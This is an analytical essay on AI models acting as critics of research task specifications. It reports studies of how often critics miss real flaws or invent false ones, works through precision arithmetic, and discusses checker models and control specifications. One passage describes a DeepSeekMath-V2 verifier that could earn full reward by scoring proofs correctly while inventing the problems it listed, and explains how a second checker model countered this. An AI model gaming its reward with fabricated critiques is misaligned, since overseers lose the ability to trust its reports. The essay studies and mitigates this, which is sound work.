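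If writing a solution takes too long, an agent's attempt can partly replace it. When Tu and colleagues added agents' programs to the ScienceAgentBench audit, GPT-5.4 identified 10 of the 12 known defects instead of 7, and Opus 4.6 identified 11 instead of 10. On BIXBench, where the models received only summaries of the attempts, Gemini 3.0 Flash improved from 11 of the 24 issues to 16, but Opus 4.6 fell from 13 to 8. A critic probably benefits more from the full program than from a summary.

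A team could also write its own standard, a checklist based on flaws that have caused trouble in its earlier specifications. The checklist would give the critic rules to apply, which seems to help with medical trials.

Researchers could fairly easily measure how much critics depend on having something to compare with the instructions. They could repeat the BIXBench audit without the reference solutions and grading scripts, and count how many of the 24 issues the models still identify. Tu and colleagues treat an instruction plus tests as the minimum input and don't report results for instructions alone. If recall stayed close to 83%, the benchmark results would be much better evidence about research briefings. A large drop would mean that the models had relied on the solutions to find the gaps.

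A direct test would use real alignment briefings and the problems that emerged when agents worked from them. Wang and colleagues used the Terminal-Bench 2 repairs as this kind of answer key. A team that keeps every version of its briefings could give the first version to a critic and count how many later repairs the critic anticipates. The score would still leave out any flaw the team never discovered, such as a false label behind a result everyone believed.

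## Invented flaws and what they cost

A critic that finds more real flaws usually invents more too, as OpenAI's researchers saw when they adjusted the length of CriticGPT's reviews. Each invented flaw takes time to check. Some can be dismissed in seconds, but others can fool a careful reader, and an author who believes one may spoil a sentence that was fine.

### Kinds of invented flaw

Here are four false comments that a critic might make on the sample statement, each of a different kind.

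| Kind | The critic's comment | Why it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Problem not in the text | "The statement never says how many of the answers are deceptive." | It says the two labels are equally common. |
| Misreading | "Eight hours in total rules out unlimited runs." | The eight-hour limit applies to each run. |
| Needless detail | "Accuracy needs a definition." | Anyone who builds classifiers knows what it means. |
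| Real thing called non-existent | "There is no chat model with this name." | M's developer released it after the critic's training data ended. |

Critics also make up requirements. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that when models rejected correct programs, many of their confident explanations relied on an unstated constraint or a speculative failure. A critic of the sample statement might object that the detector could be too slow for live traffic, though the statement doesn't ask for speed. Such an objection is harder to dismiss than a simple mistake, because the author may start to wonder whether speed should matter.

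A critic's demand for needless detail is sometimes hard to distinguish from a report of a real missing requirement, because the critic can't tell from the text who will carry out the task. An experienced agent, for example, will know what accuracy means without a definition.

Song looked for false comments that came from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In his experiment with Korean texts, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models produced 1,995 comments that matched no planted error, and he put 187 of them (9.4%) in this group. Of the 187, 136 were claims that a real tool or feature did not exist. These counts are rough because Song sorted the comments by keyword and didn't validate the result. Alignment tasks often involve recently released models and software, so their authors should expect some comments like this, which they can usually resolve with a web search.

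People also make false claims in reviews. For *HalluPeer* (2026), researchers ran an automatic detector over 13,803 human-written reviews from NeurIPS 2024, a machine learning conference, and read 200 of the passages it flagged. The errors they confirmed followed the same patterns as those in their benchmark of invented claims. A colleague's comments on a specification therefore need checking too.

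### How often models misjudge requirements

Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026), in *Two Truths and A Lie?*, tested ten OpenAI and Anthropic models on engineering requirements, without giving them examples or special training. The main document had 13 requirements from a NASA design competition for a small robotic device that moves a weight aboard the International Space Station. Three researchers, two of them with decades of experience, judged each requirement against standard criteria such as completeness and correctness, then settled their disagreements and recorded 30 problems. Each model reviewed the document 100 times, and the table gives median results for three of the models.

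| Model | Real problems found | Sound entries flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33% | 11% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 24% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 20% | 32% |

The paper's abstract credits the best Anthropic model with finding 47% of the problems, but the detailed results give that figure for GPT-5.

With a false-alarm rate of 11%, Opus 4.7 still typically raised about ten false alarms while finding about ten real problems, because the grid that the researchers filled in had 87 entries without a problem. About one of the ten false alarms came from the grid's "no issues" column. Every requirement had at least one problem, so calling a requirement sound counted as a false alarm.

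Precision for Opus 4.7 ranged from about 24% to 65% across runs of the same request, so an author who ran it once couldn't tell whether the list was one of the better ones. Newer models weren't reliably better. GPT-5.5 found only 30% of the problems, with about as many false alarms as GPT-5.

Opus 4.7 raised false alarms most often about whether a requirement followed the standard style (a median rate of 67%), and next most often about ambiguity (33%). The reported rates imply that only three requirements were sound in style and nine were unambiguous, so the medians amount to two false alarms out of three and three out of nine. Opus 4.7 never detected an unnecessary requirement, but this result appears to rest on a single example.

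The models did much better on a second document, 20 requirements for a device that fetches books for people in wheelchairs. Engineering students with no training in systems engineering had written them in 20 minutes. GPT-5's precision rose from 39% to 97%, and its false-alarm rate fell from 24% to 3%. Precision rose partly because a complaint is more likely to be right when more of the text is flawed. GPT-5's accuracy implies that roughly 58% of the entries in this grid were real problems, against 26% in the first. At that share, precision would have reached about 73% even if GPT-5 had been no better at telling flawed entries from sound ones. The rest of the gain suggests that the students' mistakes were easier to recognise. The NASA document is the better guide to a specification that has been through several drafts.

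Earlier results were similar. Shefa and colleagues cite a 2024 case study by Mahbub and colleagues in which GPT-4 looked for ambiguities, inconsistencies and omissions in sets of requirements, with precision between 41% and 61%. The two studies used different documents, so comparing them can't show whether precision has improved.

False complaints were much less common in AI reviews of scientific papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) ran AI reviewers on 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers, all without planted errors, and a panel judged every complaint. Excluding two open-weight models, fewer than 9% of each system's complaints about the astrophysics papers were clearly false. On the machine learning papers, the figure was below 10% for six of nine systems and between 11.5% and 22.7% for the other three.

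Much of the gap between the two studies may come from how they defined a false comment. Shefa and colleagues counted a complaint as false if their experts hadn't recorded it, while the panel did so only if the complaint was clearly false, and could also call it ambiguous. For example, a critic's suggestion that the sample statement say more about everyday traffic would be a false alarm under a strict answer key, but few panels would call it clearly false.

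A critic's false-alarm rate also depends on what it complains about. In the same audit, the panel rejected 30% of the leading systems' mathematical complaints about astrophysics papers and 67% of those about machine learning papers, compared with 3% of their general complaints. A critic can therefore have a low false-alarm rate because it mostly makes vague comments. Given these results, it seems worth redoing a critic's arithmetic before acting on it, for example if it claims that the detector would raise 110 false alarms for every deceptive answer it catches.

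### What high recall costs

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) compared reviewers that differed greatly in how often they rejected correct work. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. Three models then reviewed the same answers without seeing the answer key. When a reviewer rejected an answer, Gemini received the critique and revised the answer once.

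| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini itself | 85% | 35% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model | 56% | 2% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model | 4% | 0% | 52% |

Only the improvement with gpt-oss-20b was statistically significant. Its six-point lead over self-review could be chance, but the difference in how often the two rejected right answers is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.000015). A length limit cut off 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews, which Tanveer counted as acceptances. With complete reviews, the model might have caught more wrong answers, but it might also have rejected more right ones.

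These rates would have very different consequences in a specification, where most clauses are sound. If a share p of the clauses is flawed, and the critic flags a share r of the flawed clauses and a share f of the sound ones, then

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p)).

Nearly half of Gemini's answers were wrong, so even its reviews of its own answers reached a precision of 69%. Suppose instead that only four of a specification's 40 clauses are flawed. The rates below come from Tanveer's mathematics experiment and are only illustrative, because nobody has measured them for specifications.

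| Rates from | Real flaws reported | False flaws reported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's self-review | 3.4 | 12.6 | 21% |
| gpt-oss-20b's review | 2.2 | 0.7 | 76% |

Tanveer concludes that precision should matter more than detection when choosing a reviewer. That is sensible when a model revises its work automatically, as Gemini did, but the longer list could still be worthwhile for an author who reads every comment. It has 13 more comments and 1.2 more real flaws, so if each comment takes five minutes to check, the author spends an extra 65 minutes, or about 54 minutes per additional real flaw. That time is worth spending if the flaw would have wasted several days of agents' work, but not if the task is short and easy to run again.

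This calculation assumes that the author recognises all the false comments. If the author accepts one in ten of them, the longer list leads to about 1.3 needless changes, slightly more than the number of extra real flaws it reveals. High recall is therefore most useful to an author who knows the subject well and has time to check. A compromise would be to use the more critical reviewer only on the clauses that define success, where a missed flaw does the most damage.

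According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), the software project curl permanently closed its reward programme for security bugs after AI-generated reports pushed the share of reports confirmed as real bugs below 5%. At that rate, the maintainers had to read at least 20 reports for each real bug. Unlike the maintainers, who hadn't asked for these reports, the author of a specification can choose how many critics to run and when to stop reading.

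### When the author acts on a false flaw

Acting on a false comment often makes the specification longer. If the sample statement's author adds a definition of accuracy, the extra sentence may be harmless, but it could also introduce a real flaw. For instance, the author might define accuracy as the share of questions the detector gets right, even though the labels apply to answers and each question has ten answers.

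A false comment can also narrow the task. Suppose a critic objects that the word "detector" is vague, and the author responds by requiring a classifier that reads one answer at a time. The sentence is now more precise, but the agent can no longer look for deception by comparing M's ten answers to the same question. In research, the author often wants methods that nobody has thought of yet, so removing this freedom could do more harm than the vagueness did.

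At worst, an invented flaw leads the author to specify a different task. For example, a critic might claim that text alone can never reveal deception and that the agent must have M's activations. An author who believes this could supply them. The revision would look like an improvement because it would also resolve the contradiction over the linear probe. But if the author wanted a detector for models that outsiders can reach only through a chat window, the agent would now be solving the wrong problem.

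Tanveer's experiment shows the same danger on a small scale. Gemini wrongly rejected 18 of its own correct answers, then changed three of them to wrong ones. In one geometry problem, Gemini correctly answered that a set of points determines 17 circles. In its critique, it used a well-known theorem to argue that there must be fewer, and it changed its answer to 7. The other 15 answers stayed correct only because Gemini left them unchanged despite its own critique, a protection that an author who tries to address every comment doesn't have.

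### Severity labels

In Song's experiment, the critics' severity labels were a weak guide to which comments identified real errors. GPT-5.4 and the Gemini models labelled 70% of their real finds major or critical, but also 55% of their false ones. Keeping only the comments with these labels, the quickest way to shorten the list, would have raised precision from about 28% to 33% but discarded 30% of the real finds. The labels were more informative when Claude reviewed its own texts. Filtering by them would have raised precision from 25% to about 40%, but discarded 45% of the real finds. Song counted only planted errors as real, so some of the serious "false" comments may have been correct.

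*PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written paper reviews, found that about 3.6% to 16.2% of reported flaws were invented, depending on the system, but that all of the invented flaws were minor.

Critics can invent serious-sounding flaws, though. *Refute-or-Promote* describes a search for security bugs in which more than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to refute such claims, agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a weakness that could help an attacker decrypt messages. A single practical test showed that the weakness did not exist. An author who can test a serious claim should do so, even if several critics agree on it.

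### Asking for two rival readings

An author can also require more evidence for each comment. For an ambiguity, the critic would quote the passage, give two readings that a competent person might adopt, and explain how the results would differ. The comment about "one item in five" passes easily, because holding out answers and holding out questions require different code. The comment that accuracy needs a definition would probably fail. The most likely alternative reading is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct verdicts on each label, and it gives almost the same number when the labels are equally common.

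This rule also catches some misreadings. When a critic quotes "at most eight hours per run", both the critic and the author who checks the comment can see the words "per run". To report a contradiction, the critic would have to quote both passages. For a missing requirement, it could describe two submissions that follow the text but differ because of the gap.

No experiment has tested the rule on specifications, but *RTLReviewBench* (2026) provides some related evidence. It tested models as reviewers of code that describes computer chips. The models rarely missed a bug but often rejected correct designs, and asking for the reasoning before the verdict helped more than any other change the researchers observed. A critic that has to write out both readings before it calls a sentence ambiguous would also be giving its reasoning before its verdict.

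An author who discards every comment that doesn't give two good readings of the text will probably miss some real flaws. Yang and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 often flagged an ambiguous text correctly but couldn't explain the ambiguity. Newer models may do better.

A critic can also invent its evidence. In another of Tanveer's problems, about placing bishops on a chessboard, Gemini rejected a correct solution by citing an unjustified formula that gave the wrong number. *RTLReviewBench* advises treating a reviewer's explanations as claims to verify, especially if the reviewer rejects a lot of work. Two rival readings are useful because the author can check them against the text, but they don't prove that the critic is right.

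### Checking critiques with a second model

The author could hand some of the checking to another model. *DeepSeekMath-V2* gives the most detailed account of this. Its developers first trained a verifier to list the problems in a mathematical proof and score the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. The reward depended on how close the score was to an expert's, so the verifier could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score but inventing the problems it listed.

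To prevent this, mathematicians rated a sample of the verifier's critiques, and the developers used the ratings to train a second model. This checker judges whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's new reward was

reward = format × (1 − |its score − expert's score|) × checker's rating,

where format is 1 if the critique has the required layout and 0 otherwise. Suppose a proof deserves 0.5 because it skips a case, and the verifier gives it 0.5 while complaining about a line that is correct. It would have earned 1 under the old reward, but if the checker rates the critique 0, it now earns nothing.

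The average rating of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. However, the ratings came from the same checker that had supplied the reward, so some of the rise may come from the verifier learning what that checker rates highly rather than from better critiques. The developers also report that labels from an automated version of the process, which combines several checks of each critique by vote, agreed well with experts' judgments.

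They argue that checking a reported problem is easier than finding one, which makes a sensitive critic more attractive. Suppose a checker keeps 90% of the real comments and removes 80% of the false ones. The list based on Gemini's rates would shrink to about 3.1 real flaws and 2.5 false ones, a precision of 55%. The author would then learn of more real flaws than with gpt-oss-20b's rates, and read only about two more false comments. These filtering rates are invented, and a team would have to measure its own.

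A checker would probably catch some kinds of invented flaw better than others. It can check whether the statement gives the share of deceptive answers, and with web access it can find out whether a model exists. It's less able to judge whether a detail is needless, because that depends on who will do the work. It could also make the same assumption about the labels as the author and reject a correct comment on them.

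Quotations can also mislead a checker. The detector built for *HalluPeer* sometimes flagged reviewers for false claims they were only quoting from the paper. A checker could make the same mistake when a critic quotes the sample statement's labelling rule to dispute it. The checker should therefore receive the specification along with the critique, and judge the critic's own claim separately from any text the critic quotes.

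### Sound specifications as controls

None of these methods measures how often a particular critic invents flaws. An author can measure this by giving the critic specifications with no known flaws and counting the flaws it reports. For the sample statement, a suitable control would be a repaired version that holds out whole questions, allows a single run, and includes the questions along with the answers. If the critic still reports a flaw in the split, it probably isn't reading closely.

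Someone has to judge each complaint, as with comments that match no planted flaw. The panel for *Auditing AI peer reviewers* did this with its control papers, and its results show why the number of false complaints matters as well as their share. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 a more structured prompt for the machine learning papers, its clearly false complaints fell from 12 to 9. Its total complaints fell from 131 to 69 because it made far fewer general comments. The false share therefore rose from 9% to 13%, although a reader would have had fewer false complaints to deal with.

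The controls should match the flawed specifications in length and subject, so that only the flaws distinguish them. *RTLReviewBench* recommends measuring both missed bugs and wrongly rejected designs on matched examples. It also recommends using real defects where possible, because artificial ones had made its reviewers look better at finding bugs than they were. A team's old drafts and their repaired versions could supply such pairs.

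A small set of sound specifications, used as controls, can only rule out a very poor critic. A critic that makes no false complaints about 15 of them could still wrongly criticise up to 18% of sound specifications in the long run, since a critic with that error rate would pass all 15 about 5% of the time (0.82¹⁵). Most teams don't have many more than 15, but they can get more data from each one by counting complaints per clause, and they can add the results of every later review.
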